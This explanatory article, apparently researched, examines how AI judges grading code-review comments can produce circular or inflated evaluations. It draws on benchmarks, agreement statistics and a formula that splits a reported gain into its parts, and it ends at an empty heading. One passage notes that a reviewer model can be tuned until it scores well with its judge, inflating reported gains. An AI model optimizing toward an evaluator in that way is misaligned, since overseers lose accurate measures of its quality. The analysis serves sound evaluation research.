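# Circular evaluation: when AI judges grade AI outputs without human verification

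## How AI-graded evaluation works and what makes it circular

AI-graded evaluation measures the quality of an AI system's output by asking an AI model, the judge, to grade it. The judge is nearly always a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then follows written instructions. Researchers call the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and apply it to summaries, search results, chatbot answers and AI-written comments about code. The evaluation is circular when the judge shares errors, signals or origins with the system it grades and nothing outside the models confirms the grades.

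Teams use AI judges mostly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, attribute the method's adoption to the cost of human evaluation and the difficulty of scaling it. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, often match human opinion poorly. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, also cite speed. Human assessors of search results need training, coordination and long hours of labelling, whereas a model returns labels almost at once. Microsoft already uses OpenAI's GPT models to label search results in Bing.

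Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CRJudgeBench* that AI coding agents can produce more code than human reviewers can reliably check, and that verifying every AI-written comment on that code by hand takes a great deal of labour. They had 48,027 review comments left after automatic filtering. Having experts jointly label them all was not feasible, so they cut the set to 1,031. But AI judging also costs money. In one file-conversion test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files.

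### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a prompt that describes the task and includes the output to grade and usually some grading rules. It returns text, from which a script extracts a number, a label or a preference. In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write this as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is a candidate output and R is the result. R can be a score for each candidate, a ranking of them or a selection of the best. In practice, three forms of grading cover most code review.

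The simplest method is to score one output at a time. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), the judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rated review comments from 1 to 10 for clarity and for relevance to the code change. An accept-or-reject verdict works the same way, but with only two possible scores. The judge has no second output for comparison, so what a 7 or an "accept" means depends on the prompt and the judge's own tendencies.

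A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarizes earlier findings on the trade-off between this method and scoring outputs one at a time. Comparison tends to agree better with human judgments because each output gives the judge a reference point for the other, but it also makes the judge more sensitive to surface traits such as length and tone. Single-output scoring is easier to fool with text written for that purpose. Comparison also takes more computation, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs. The order of the outputs can change the verdict, so researchers often run the comparison twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

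In matching, the judge compares outputs with an answer key. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) takes its test cases from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs, and each case contains one known defect. Its judge labels a comment "Bug Hit" if the comment identifies that defect or directly relates to it, and "Valid Suggestion" if it offers constructive feedback on something else. The main score is the share of cases with at least one "Bug Hit". Matching is a narrower task than scoring, but flaws in the answer key limit the accuracy of the result.

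### Comments, validity and agreement

Programmers who work together rarely change the shared code directly. They open a pull request, a proposal to change certain lines, and colleagues review it before anyone merges it into the project. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* explains that a reviewer can comment on a particular line, suggest replacement text, and finish by approving the proposal or requesting changes. A reviewer model does part of this work by reading the proposed change and writing the comments.

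A review comment is valid if its technical claim is true of the code. Its wording reveals little about whether it is valid. Pan and colleagues illustrate this by changing a word or two in correct comments, for instance turning "These imports are not used" into "These imports are used". (An import is a line that brings in code from elsewhere.) Both sentences are fluent and relevant, so the only way to tell which is right is to check the code. Often the lines on display are not enough, because the answer depends on a definition or a test in another file. A valid comment may still not be useful, because it can be too trivial to act on.

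Precision and recall are two standard measures of a reviewer's work. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines precision as the fraction of the model's findings that match real issues, and recall as the fraction of real issues that the model finds. Suppose a pull request contains ten defects and the reviewer model posts eight comments, six of which each identify a different defect. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. A model can trade one for the other by commenting more or less freely. On the multi-round reviews assembled in *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 0.579 and a recall of 0.630, while DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.625 and 0.455. Precision against an answer key can understate how many comments are valid, because human reviewers do not write down every defect and a correct comment may match nothing in the key.

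Two raters who label the same comments will agree on some by chance, so the share on which they agree overstates their reliability. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement *p* and chance agreement *c*, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) uses an AI judge to sort comments into three labels: confirmed by a human reviewer, plausible but absent from the human reviews, or fabricated. He drew 30 of the judge's verdicts, ten for each label, and labelled the comments again on a form that hid the judge's answer. The two sets of labels agreed on 25 of 30 comments, or 83.3%. Because the judge had used each label for a third of the sample, chance agreement is one third, and kappa is (0.833 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.75. The sample is small, so the 95% interval around the raw agreement is wide, from about 66%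 to 93%.

### Tracing a reported gain

A team might build a new version of its reviewer model and have an AI judge read the comments from both versions. The judge accepts 80% of version A's comments and 90% of version B's. The team reports a 10-point gain, although no human has read any of the comments. If each version posted 1,000 comments, the figures are based on the following.

| Reported item | How the team got it | What supports it |
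|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comments per version | A count of posted comments | The record of the pull requests |
| 80% for version A | 800 acceptances out of 1,000 | The judge's verdicts |
| 90% for version B | 900 acceptances out of 1,000 | The judge's verdicts |
| A gain of 10 points | 90 minus 80 | The same verdicts |
| "Version B is the better reviewer" | An inference from the gain | The assumption that acceptance tracks validity equally well for both versions |

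Only the count has support outside the judge, and it doesn't measure quality. The verdicts depend on the judge's training, its prompt, the code it saw and any answer key it had. People at the company probably wrote the prompt, but it gives instructions and contains no evidence about whether comment 417 is true. If the judge had run the project's tests and seen one fail, its verdict on that comment would rest on how the code behaved. In this example, every verdict ultimately rests on a model's judgment. The 10-point difference may reflect more valid comments or a judge that errs more often in version B's favour, and the two percentages would be the same either way. They also don't measure recall, because the judge never looked for defects that both versions missed.

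An evaluation is circular if its scores depend only on models that share errors, signals or origins with the system under evaluation, with no outside evidence to check them. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an evaluation signal that leaks into the system. The wider definition also covers a judge and a system that learned the same mistakes without ever exchanging anything. It includes such cases because, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains, agreement alone does not show whether two models each reasoned correctly, met the same test material in training, or inherited the same decision habits.

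If the judge had no connection to the reviewer model, the team's gain would still be unverified, but the evaluation would not be circular. In practice, it is hard to establish that two models are unconnected, because developers train different models on overlapping text and seldom publish what they used.

### How judge and system become connected

The judge and the system it grades are most plainly connected when both use the same model. If version B runs on the model that also grades it, the model can misread the code, write a false comment, and then accept that comment because it misreads the code the same way again. Judges also tend to rate their own writing above equally good work from other models, which is called self-preference.

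Models from the same family, such as two sizes or releases from one developer, share much of their design and training text. In the chatbot test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, the judge belongs to the same family as one of the models being compared. The paper lists this as a limitation and recommends a judge from another family for any comparison between vendors.

Models from different companies can be related through their training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three large models each write answers to 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models from other developers on those answers. They then used the large models as judges. For most pairs, the judges favoured the small models trained on the judges' own answers. A reviewer model trained on comments written by GPT-4o and then graded by GPT-4o has the same connection to its judge, even if it comes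 from another company.

Prompts can also make evaluation circular. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, an essay on a University of New Hampshire site, warns that in most set-ups the judging prompt closely mirrors the prompt that produced the output. If a reviewer model is told to flag every missing error check, and the judge is told to reward comments about missing error checks, the reviewer will score well whether or not the checks matter. The essay also claims that better prompts cannot fix the problem. That is a strong claim for so short a piece, and the experiments behind it concern search and question answering, not code.

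A model can also write the answer key. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, the judge first writes what it considers an ideal review comment, then grades the real comment using that text as an implicit reference. The reference contains only what the judge supplied, even though the procedure resembles matching against an answer key.

The last route, a judge inside the system, has the clearest measurements. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues tested 60 search systems from a 2024 shared task using UMBRELA, an AI judge that grades how relevant a document is to a query. On the original systems, UMBRELA's grades and human assessors' grades differed on which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs. When the researchers re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored them again, this rose to 18%. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA as judge, but between 0.68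 and 0.72 with human grades. This is an extreme case by design, since the same grades were used to sort and score the results. The re-sorting also improved the results by the human grades, but UMBRELA's scores greatly overstated how good the systems were.

None of these routes requires bad faith. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, point out that developers may happen to train with a model like the judge, write similar prompts or optimise for a similar answer key. A connection between system and judge removes the grounds for treating the judge's approval as independent, but it does not show how large the resulting error is, or even that there is one.

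### Problems that resemble circularity

Judges also make random errors. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. A team can detect such changes by running the judge twice, and if they are unrelated to which version wrote the comment, they do not, on average, create a gap between two equally good versions. A shared misreading, however, recurs on every run, and grading more comments does not average it out.

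Leaked test questions are a separate fault from circularity. A reviewer model may have seen the pull requests in training, along with the human discussion that points out the defect. Its comments will then be correct, and a human grader would accept them too, but they are little evidence of how it handles new code. The remedy is fresh material, so Kumar took his pull requests from the six months before he froze his collection. Fresh pull requests don't fix a circular evaluation, because the judge is still connected to the system it grades. The two faults also seem to affect different models. Li, Sun and colleagues found that related judges showed the strongest bias when grading the smallest models the team had trained, whereas leaked test data usually benefits larger models more, since they memorise better.

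AI grading can avoid circularity if people check the judge first. Zheng and colleagues tested their judges before relying on them. Four senior developers labelled a random tenth of the generated review comments for whether each had hit a real defect. The researchers then compared several automatic methods with those labels using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Word-overlap metrics scored 0.21 and 0.27, judges that rated comments for general quality scored 0.55 to 0.60, and judges that matched comments to known defects scored 0.67 to 0.73. The comparison somewhat favours matching, because the developers had also labelled comments by whether they hit a defect. Still, readers of the later results know how closely the chosen judge agrees with experienced developers.

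A second AI judge is a weaker check, because both judges could share a blind spot. Kumar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade 127 comments that GPT-5.2 had already labelled, and the kappa between the two was 0.616. This is useful evidence that his ranking of test conditions does not depend on one model's quirks. Outside evidence can also come after the grading. According to Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, engineers at the design company Canva test search changes on queries and target items that a language model generates, and then run live experiments with users.

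A check of this kind applies only to the systems it included. UMBRELA had agreed well with human assessors until the systems began to use its grades. The team with the 10-point gain would therefore need to include comments from both version A and version B in its human audit sample, a random set of comments that qualified people label without seeing the judge's verdicts.

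## How well AI judges detect wrong code-review comments

A judge that accepts 90% of version B's comments may have separated valid comments from invalid ones, or it may accept almost anything. These cases can be distinguished by the true acceptance rate, *s*, which is the share of valid comments the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate, *f*, which is the share of invalid comments it accepts. A useful judge has a high *s* and a low *f*. Measuring either rate requires a set of comments that people have already checked against the code. Pan and colleagues published such a set, CRJudgeBench, in September 2026. Most of the judges they tested accepted nearly all the valid comments, but all of them also accepted most of the invalid ones.

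### How CRJudgeBench works

Pan and colleagues started with the 1,000 most-starred Python projects on GitHub and kept the large, active ones. They used a language model to discard pull requests that a reader could not follow from public material, and Python experts checked the results on a random sample of 383. Further filters removed bot comments, compliments, duplicates and remarks about formatting. The experts then read comments from the ten most-starred projects.

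The experts labelled each comment as technically correct or incorrect, settled disagreements by discussion, and dropped any comment they could not judge from the available material. This left 764 valid comments and 65 invalid ones (7.8%). To get more errors, they altered copies of valid comments. In 130 cases they reversed a statement, as in the example about unused imports. In 88 they changed the name of a piece of code, such as `test_nanmedian` to `test_nanmedian_impl`. In the other 152 they kept the wording but moved the comment to a different place in the same pull request. A language model drafted the alterations, and the experts confirmed that each altered comment was wrong in its final location. These 370 additions brought the set to 1,199 comments, 435 of them invalid.

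The test used 359 of the comments, 229 valid and 130 invalid. The rest were for training, and no pull request had comments in both sets. Each judge was an agent, a model that could search files and run tests from a command line and read the results before answering. It had the project's code from before the change and the change itself in a separate file. It could not see other people's replies to the comment, which might have given away the answer. It then gave a single verdict, true or false.

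### What the judges caught

| Judge | Valid comments accepted (of 229) | Invalid comments caught (of 130) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 226 (98.69%) | 49 (37.69%) | 76.60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 226 (98.69%) | 27 (20.77%) | 70.47% |
| Kimi K3 | 226 (98.69%) | 25 (19.23%) | 69.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 226 (98.69%) | 15 (11.54%) | 67.13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 220 (96.07%) | 16 (12.31%) | 65.74% |
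| GPT-5.5 | 223 (97.38%) | 12 (9.23%) | 65.46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 201 (87.77%) | 3 (2.31%) | 56.82% |

The percentages for valid comments are the values of *s*. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong comments the judge failed to catch, which is 79.23% for GLM-5.3 and 90.77% for GPT-5.5.

The accuracy scores make the judges look better than they are. A judge that accepted every comment would score 63.79%, because that is the share of valid comments in the test. GPT-5.5 scored less than two points higher with access to the whole project, and Qwen3-Coder scored lower. Acceptance by GLM-5.3 was weak evidence that a comment was valid, because 226 of the 329 comments it accepted (69%) were valid, compared with 64% in the whole test. Its rejections were more reliable, with 27 of 30 correct, but it made very few of them.

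The order of the judges is uncertain because the sample has only 130 invalid comments. The 95% intervals for the share caught overlap, at about 15% to 29% for GLM-5.3 and 7% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, and both are well below half. Accuracy also varied by project and was lowest on PostHog, which has over ten million lines of code. Pan and colleagues suggest that larger projects are harder to judge, but the 359 comments are spread over several projects, which leaves few for each.

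Pan and colleagues trained a judge called Sentinel, starting from Qwen3-Coder-30B. During training, a stronger model with access to the experts' label suggested what to inspect next. For the comment "Unused import", the untrained judge searched the old version of the file, found no such import, and was about to reject a valid comment. The import was in a part of the change that the judge had not yet read. After training on many such steps, the judge caught 49 invalid comments, up from 3, and wrongly rejected fewer valid ones. A judge's accuracy therefore depends a good deal on where it looks, but some of the gain may be specific to the three kinds of alteration in the test, because the training comments contained the same three.

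### Credit for repairing a comment

Pan and colleagues score the judges leniently. A model sometimes found the error in a comment, corrected it, and then judged the corrected version. They therefore count a judge as right if its final verdict matches the experts' label or if it explicitly identified and correctly repaired the error.

If a comment is altered to read "These imports are used", a judge might note that the imports are unused, treat the missing "not" as a slip, and still answer "true". The judge has read the code correctly and gets credit under the rule. But a script that collects only verdicts would record an acceptance, and the false comment would count in the reviewer model's favour. For anyone who relies on verdicts alone, the relevant figure is the share of invalid comments that the judge rejected.

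The rule can only raise the share caught, so the final verdicts are at best as good as the table shows. They might be worse, but it is unclear by how much, because Pan and colleagues don't report how many repairs were credited, and the acceptance rates they report separately exactly match those implied by the credited results.

### Altered comments and real mistakes

The main limitation of CRJudgeBench is that 370 of its 435 invalid comments (85%) are altered copies of valid ones, and only 65 are real mistakes by human reviewers. The results don't separate the two groups, so the judges may do better or worse on real mistakes than the table suggests.

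Reversed statements might be easier or harder for a judge to catch than real mistakes. A reversed statement directly contradicts the code, which should make it easy to catch, but it can also look like a typo, and the need for a repair rule suggests that models sometimes read it that way. A real mistake is more likely to come from a misunderstanding, such as when a reviewer doesn't know that another function already handles the problem. Such a mistake may be harder to catch because the judge has to discover the fact the reviewer missed.

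A moved comment may be true of some code in the pull request, but not of the code it is now attached to. The wrong location can mislead a programmer, but a team that mainly wants to know whether its reviewer model finds real problems may care less about a misplaced comment than about a false one.

The instructions probably also had some effect. The published prompt includes the sentence "Missing evidence is not proof of an error." This is reasonable advice, but it encourages a judge that searches and finds nothing to accept the comment. A judge instructed to require support for every claim might catch more invalid comments but also reject more valid ones.

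Pan and colleagues excluded known bot accounts, so CRJudgeBench tests how well judges assess comments written by people. Reviewer models may make different errors, so the numbers above don't directly apply to them. Still, there is little reason to trust a judge elsewhere without a check when it misses four in five errors here.

### Studies that found good agreement

Other researchers have reported AI judges that agree well with people. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to grade 176,613 review comments. Two of the researchers labelled a random 100 by hand, resolved their differences, and compared their labels with the judge's. Cohen's kappa was 1.00 for civility, 0.88 for the type of issue, 0.85 for relevance, 0.82 for the nature of the comment (whether it prescribes, describes or asks), 0.76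 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity. They took this as strong evidence that the model can judge reliably. The later *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* uses the same criteria and judge.

None of the six criteria measures whether the comment is true, so a judge could reach a perfect kappa on all six and still accept every reversed comment in CRJudgeBench. Like Pan and colleagues, Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that their judge scored generously. With an early prompt, it tended to give 9s and 10s on every criterion, and the scores spread out only after they added detailed descriptions and a reference comment.

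Kumar comes closer to testing whether comments are true. His "fabricated" label covers comments that make factually incorrect claims, describe bugs that don't exist or refer to code outside the material provided, so the kappa of 0.75 between the judge's labels and the blind relabelling partly measures agreement about validity. But he sampled ten comments from each of the judge's labels, which is a good way to check how often each label is right and a much less reliable way to estimate how many false comments the judge missed.

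When only a small sample of a judge's accepted comments is checked, three more false ones can make the judge look mediocre instead of fairly good. Suppose a judge labels 300 of 1,000 comments as fabricated, 270 of them correctly, and accepts the other 700. If 2 of 20 sampled acceptances are false, we would estimate that the judge missed about 70 false comments and caught 79% of them all. If 5 of the 20 are false, the estimate changes to about 175 missed and 61% caught.

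In Kumar's comparison of two judges, agreement was highest, at 85.4%, on comments for which the reviewer model had received the most context. He attributes this to a rise in fabrication, which made the "fabricated" label easier to apply. If he is right, some errors by reviewer models are blatant enough for judges to catch, and results on CRJudgeBench's one-word alterations would understate how well judges detect such errors.

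Zheng and colleagues tested the same three judge models on two questions and found that the choice of question affected agreement with the developers more than the choice of model did. Asking whether a comment matched a known defect, instead of asking about its general quality, raised each model's weighted kappa with the developers by 0.12 or 0.13. Switching models on the same question changed it by at most 0.06.

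Matching a comment to a known defect is easier than checking whether an unfamiliar claim is true, because someone has already established that the defect exists. A false comment and a true comment about a different defect both count as misses, so even excellent agreement on matching is weak evidence of how well the judge can tell the two apart.

### Why both sets of results can hold

The gap between these studies and CRJudgeBench remains when both are measured by kappa. The counts in the table above give a kappa of 0.23 for GLM-5.3, 0.13 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.08 for GPT-5.5. These values and Sentinel's 0.42 are all well below the 0.64 that Llama-3.1-70B achieved on clarity, its weakest criterion. The most likely explanation is that it is harder to judge whether a comment is true than whether it is clear, relevant or a match.

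The mix of valid and invalid comments also matters, especially for raw agreement. The next table applies GLM-5.3's two acceptance rates to three mixes, assuming the rates stay the same. The top row uses the share of invalid comments the experts found before adding alterations, and the middle row uses the share in the test.

| Invalid comments in the sample | Raw agreement with experts | Kappa | Invalid share of accepted comments |
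|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 92.6% | 0.27 | 6.4% |
| 36.2% | 70.5% | 0.23 | 31.3% |
| 50% | 59.7% | 0.19 | 44.5% |

The judge agrees with experts on 93% of a sample of ordinary human comments but on 60% of another sample, although its blind spots are the same in both. A team that tested it only on the first sample might reasonably think it excellent.

Kappa is less affected by this but becomes unstable when errors are rare. If 8 of 100 sampled comments are invalid and the judge accepts all 92 valid ones, kappa is 0.38 when the judge catches 2 of the 8 and 0.75 when it catches 5. Raw agreement rises only from 94% to 97%. A random sample of 100 human comments may not contain enough errors to measure how well a judge detects them.

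Pan and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who found that developers rejected 56.3% of the comments in their study from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI review tool. Developers also reject comments for being redundant or out of scope, so the share that are false must be lower. Still, the 7.8% of human comments found to be false is a poor estimate of the share among AI-written ones.

The judges also differed in their access to the code. Those in CRJudgeBench could search the whole project and run tests, yet they agreed with people least. The judge in the study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues saw only the code change. More access would not have helped it much in judging clarity, which doesn't depend on what other files contain. Judging whether a comment is true often requires that access, but the CRJudgeBench results show that access isn't enough.

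Which code the human labellers read matters for the same reason. If a person and a judge both see only the same ten lines, they may agree that a comment about a missing check is correct, and both be wrong because the check is in another file.

### Three judges on the same comments

*CR-Bench-v2* shows how much judges can differ on the same material. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each labelled the comments that nine review systems made on 174 pull requests. The labels were "Bug Hit", "Valid Suggestion" and "Noise", which covers comments that are incorrect, irrelevant or impossible to act on. The usefulness rate is the share of comments that a judge labels "Bug Hit" or "Valid Suggestion".

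For comments that GPT-5-mini wrote in a single pass, the usefulness rate was 95.5% with GPT-5.4 as judge, 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judges differed much less on the share of known defects that the comments identified, with 25.9%, 21.3% and 23.0% respectively. The prompt may explain why. It contained a description of the known defect, the names of the files in its fix, and the comment with its location, but none of the code. The judge could compare the comment with the defect description, but if the comment was about something else, the judge had to rely on how plausible it sounded to decide whether it was correct.

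Four models each reviewed the pull requests both in a single pass and with rounds of self-criticism and revision. Under all three judges, every model found a larger share of the known defects with revision, and 8 of the 12 differences were statistically significant. The judges did not agree on every ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored GPT-5.2's revised reviews above GPT-5-mini's, 32.2% to 28.2%, while the other two judges put GPT-5-mini ahead by about three points. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so this disagreement may only be noise.

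The differences varied more in size than in direction. The researchers tried three versions of the judging prompt on GPT-5.2's comments. Each cell below gives the usefulness rate, in percent, for the single pass and then for the revised review.

| Judge | Balanced prompt | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7 → 89.5 | 38.2 → 50.7 | 44.0 → 52.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.1 → 99.4 | 94.3 → 98.8 | 35.4 → 53.0 |
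| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.8 → 80.4 | 41.1 → 51.0 | 15.4 → 43.8 |

Revision came out ahead in all nine comparisons, but the gain ranged from 0.3 to 28.4 points on the same two sets of comments. The prompts' names don't reliably predict the rates, since the lenient version produced the lowest rates for two of the judges. The balanced version told judges to choose "Noise" only for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful, which probably explains many of its high rates.

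The researchers conclude that comparisons within one judge are more reliable than absolute scores. That seems right, because a judge that overrates two systems equally can still rank them correctly. Agreement among three judges is also better evidence than one judge's ranking. But all three could share a preference for the longer or more confident comments that revision may produce, and then their agreement would not show that the comments were better.

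Two software engineers and a technical director independently labelled 60 comments from GPT-5.2's revised reviews to check one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It matched the majority label on 43 comments, or 71.7% (95% interval about 59% to 81%), and matched none of the three experts on the other 17.

The experts often disagreed. Pairs of experts gave the same label on 48% to 75% of the comments, and the judge's highest agreement with any one expert was 72%, so by this measure it behaved much like another member of the group. It may be good enough to replace one opinion among several, which the researchers also tested formally. But when experts disagree this much, their labels are an uncertain basis for calling a comment right or wrong.

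Much of the judge's error came from labeling a "Bug Hit" as a "Valid Suggestion". This lowers the measured share of known defects found but doesn't change the usefulness rate, because both labels count as useful. So even within one study, the 71.7% figure can't be converted into a single error rate for the scores. It also covers only one of the three judges and one of the nine review systems; the others had no such check. The result is further complicated because another Claude model wrote the defect descriptions used as the answer key.

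The meaning of a figure like "kappa of 0.75 with human experts" depends on what the judge and the experts were deciding. If they were assessing tone, relevance or a match to a known defect, the figure is no evidence that the judge can recognise a false claim. If they were assessing truth, the overall figure matters less than the number of invalid comments in the sample and the share of them that the judge caught. Five invalid comments are too few to estimate that share reliably, however many valid comments the sample contains.

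A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which reviewer model wrote the comments that people labelled, since the judge may catch a weak model's clumsy fabrications but miss a stronger model's well-written mistakes.

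## How judging errors change a reported gain

The judge in the running example accepts 80% of version A's comments and 90% of version B's. The true change depends on the judge's true acceptance rate, *s*, its false acceptance rate, *f*, and, most importantly, whether either rate differs between the versions.

### The score formula

Let *p* be the share of a version's comments that are valid. The judge accepts a share *s* of the valid comments and a share *f* of the rest, so the team reports a score, *R*, of

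*R* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Suppose 500 of 1,000 comments are valid, and the judge accepts 99% of valid comments (*s* = 0.99) and 79% of invalid ones (*f* = 0.79), which are roughly GLM-5.3's rates on CRJudgeBench. The judge accepts 495 valid comments and 395 invalid ones, so the team reports that 89% of the comments are valid.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same relationship, which dates from work on medical screening tests in the 1970s, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the raw score is too high when few outputs are valid and too low when most are. The two kinds of error balance when *p* equals *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*). For a judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, they balance when 75% of outputs are valid. For a judge with *s* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.79, they balance only when almost 99% are valid, so this judge overstates the quality of practically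 any reviewer model.

### Splitting a gain into its parts

Write 1 for version A and 2 for version B. Now imagine that the judge graded version B's comments with the error rates it had on version A's. The score would be *p*₂*s*₁ + (1 − *p*₂)*f*₁. Only a change in validity can separate version A's actual score from this imagined one, and only a change in error rates can separate the imagined score from version B's actual one. Adding the two steps gives

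*R*₂ − *R*₁ = (*s*₁ − *f*₁)(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + *p*₂(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)(*f*₂ − *f*₁)

| Part of the gain | What it measures |
|---|---|
| (*s*₁ − *f*₁)(*p*₂ − *p*₁) | The true change in validity, scaled by how well the judge separates valid from invalid comments |
| *p*₂(*s*₂ − *s*₁) | The change in how readily the judge accepts valid comments |
| (1 − *p*₂)(*f*₂ − *f*₁) | The change in how readily the judge accepts invalid comments |

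Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives an equivalent split for companies that use AI judges to decide which product changes to release. The split is exact but not unique. Starting from version B's error rates instead would give the same total but divide it differently whenever validity and error rates both change. The true improvement is always *p*₂ − *p*₁, so the parts explain where a reported gain came from, but they don't show what percentage of it is real.

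### Why a lenient judge shrinks gains

A judge that is equally lenient to both versions inflates their scores but shrinks the gain between them. When *s* and *f* stay the same, the reported gain is (*s* − *f*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁). With *s* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.79, the multiplier is 0.20, so a true rise from 50% to 60% valid appears as a rise from 89% to 91%. Replacing an invalid comment with a valid one raises the chance of acceptance only from 79% to 99%, because the judge would probably have accepted the invalid one anyway.

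A 2-point gain is also hard to tell from chance, because with 1,000 independent comments per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points. A perfect judge would show the full 10-point gain with a margin of about 4.3 points. A team using the lenient judge would need roughly nine times as many comments to get equally strong evidence of the improvement, and might discard a better reviewer model if it stopped at 1,000.

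A judge can even make a real gain look like a loss. On CRJudgeBench, Qwen3-Coder-30B accepted correct outputs at a rate (*s*) about 10 percentage points lower than its rate for incorrect ones (*f*). If those rates held elsewhere, a true rise from 50% to 60% correct would lower the reported score by about one point.

As long as *s* is above *f* and neither rate changes between versions, though, any gain the judge reports when validity has stayed flat or fallen is due to chance.

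### Four explanations for the same 10 points

The table gives four sets of assumptions, each of which produces exactly 80% for version A and 90% for version B.

| Judge | *s* for both versions | *f*, A → B | Valid comments, A → B | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 → 0 | 80% → 90% | +10 points |
| Equally lenient to both | 0.99 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 5% → 55% | +50 points |
| More lenient to B | 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.81 | 50% → 50% | None |
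| Still more lenient to B | 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.84 | 50% → 40% | −10 points |

In the bottom row, the drop in validity lowers the score by 3.8 points and the rise in *f* raises it by 13.8. The team can't tell from its data which row is correct, because the verdict counts are identical in all four.

Outside knowledge makes the "equally lenient" row hard to believe as it stands, because a reviewer model whose comments are right only 5% of the time would be nearly useless, and its users would probably have noticed. The row's figures are also very sensitive to *f*. If *f* were 0.75 for both versions instead of 0.79, the same report would imply a rise from about 21% to 63%.

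The formula also limits how much of a gain can be false. If *s* doesn't change and validity hasn't risen, *f* must rise by at least 10 / (1 − *p*₂) points to produce a 10-point gain. That is 20 points when half of version B's comments are valid, 50 points when 80% are, and 100 points, from zero to one, when 90% are. Large false gains from a rise in *f* are therefore mainly a risk for systems that are often wrong. A 1-point gain requires only a tenth of the rise, and many reported improvements are closer to that size.

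### What can raise the false acceptance rate

One cause is better writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, found that judges can prefer long answers to shorter ones that are clearer or more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes judges similarly confusing surface features with substance when they grade clinical text. A new version of a reviewer model might state its claims more confidently, name the function involved and propose a fix, all without being right more often. Such changes could make a judge more likely to accept both valid and invalid comments, but a judge that already accepts 99% of the valid ones can accept few more of them, so nearly all of the effect would be on *f*.

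The size of the effect depends on the judge. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the preference for length varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's. If version B is written in a style this judge scores highly, or if the team tuned version B until it scored well with the judge, *f* can rise substantially.

Comments can also become harder to check. An older paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges* (2024), models a judge as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise marking the answer "correct" at a fixed rate. For Llama-2-70B it estimated the probability at 0.66 and the rate at 0.99, which makes *f* about 0.34. If version B comments on more complicated code and the probability falls to 0.50, *f* rises to about 0.50, while *s* stays above 0.99. This happens without any preference for version B,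 because the judge accepts nearly every comment it can't work out and version B has more of them.

A change in the kinds of mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose a judge accepts 31% of blatant errors and 91% of subtle ones, whichever version wrote them. If half of version A's invalid comments are blatant errors but only a sixth of version B's are, *f* rises from 0.61 to 0.81. If version B merely exchanged blatant errors for subtle ones, validity stays at 50% and the whole 10-point gain is false. But version B would have the same mix of errors if it replaced 200 of version A's 250 blatant errors per 1,000 comments with valid comments. Validity would then rise from 50% to 70%, and the reported score from 80% to 93.6%. The reported gain of 13.6 points would understate the real gain of 20, so a higher *f* for the new version does not prove that a gain is false.

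Finally, the team may have changed the judge. If version A's 80% dates from last spring and someone has since updated the judge model or reworded its prompt, both rates can move even though the comments are of the same kind. The prompt comparison in *CR-Bench-v2* showed how far rewording alone can move a score. Regrading version A's stored comments with the current judge removes this problem and takes little effort.

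### Why more test items do not help

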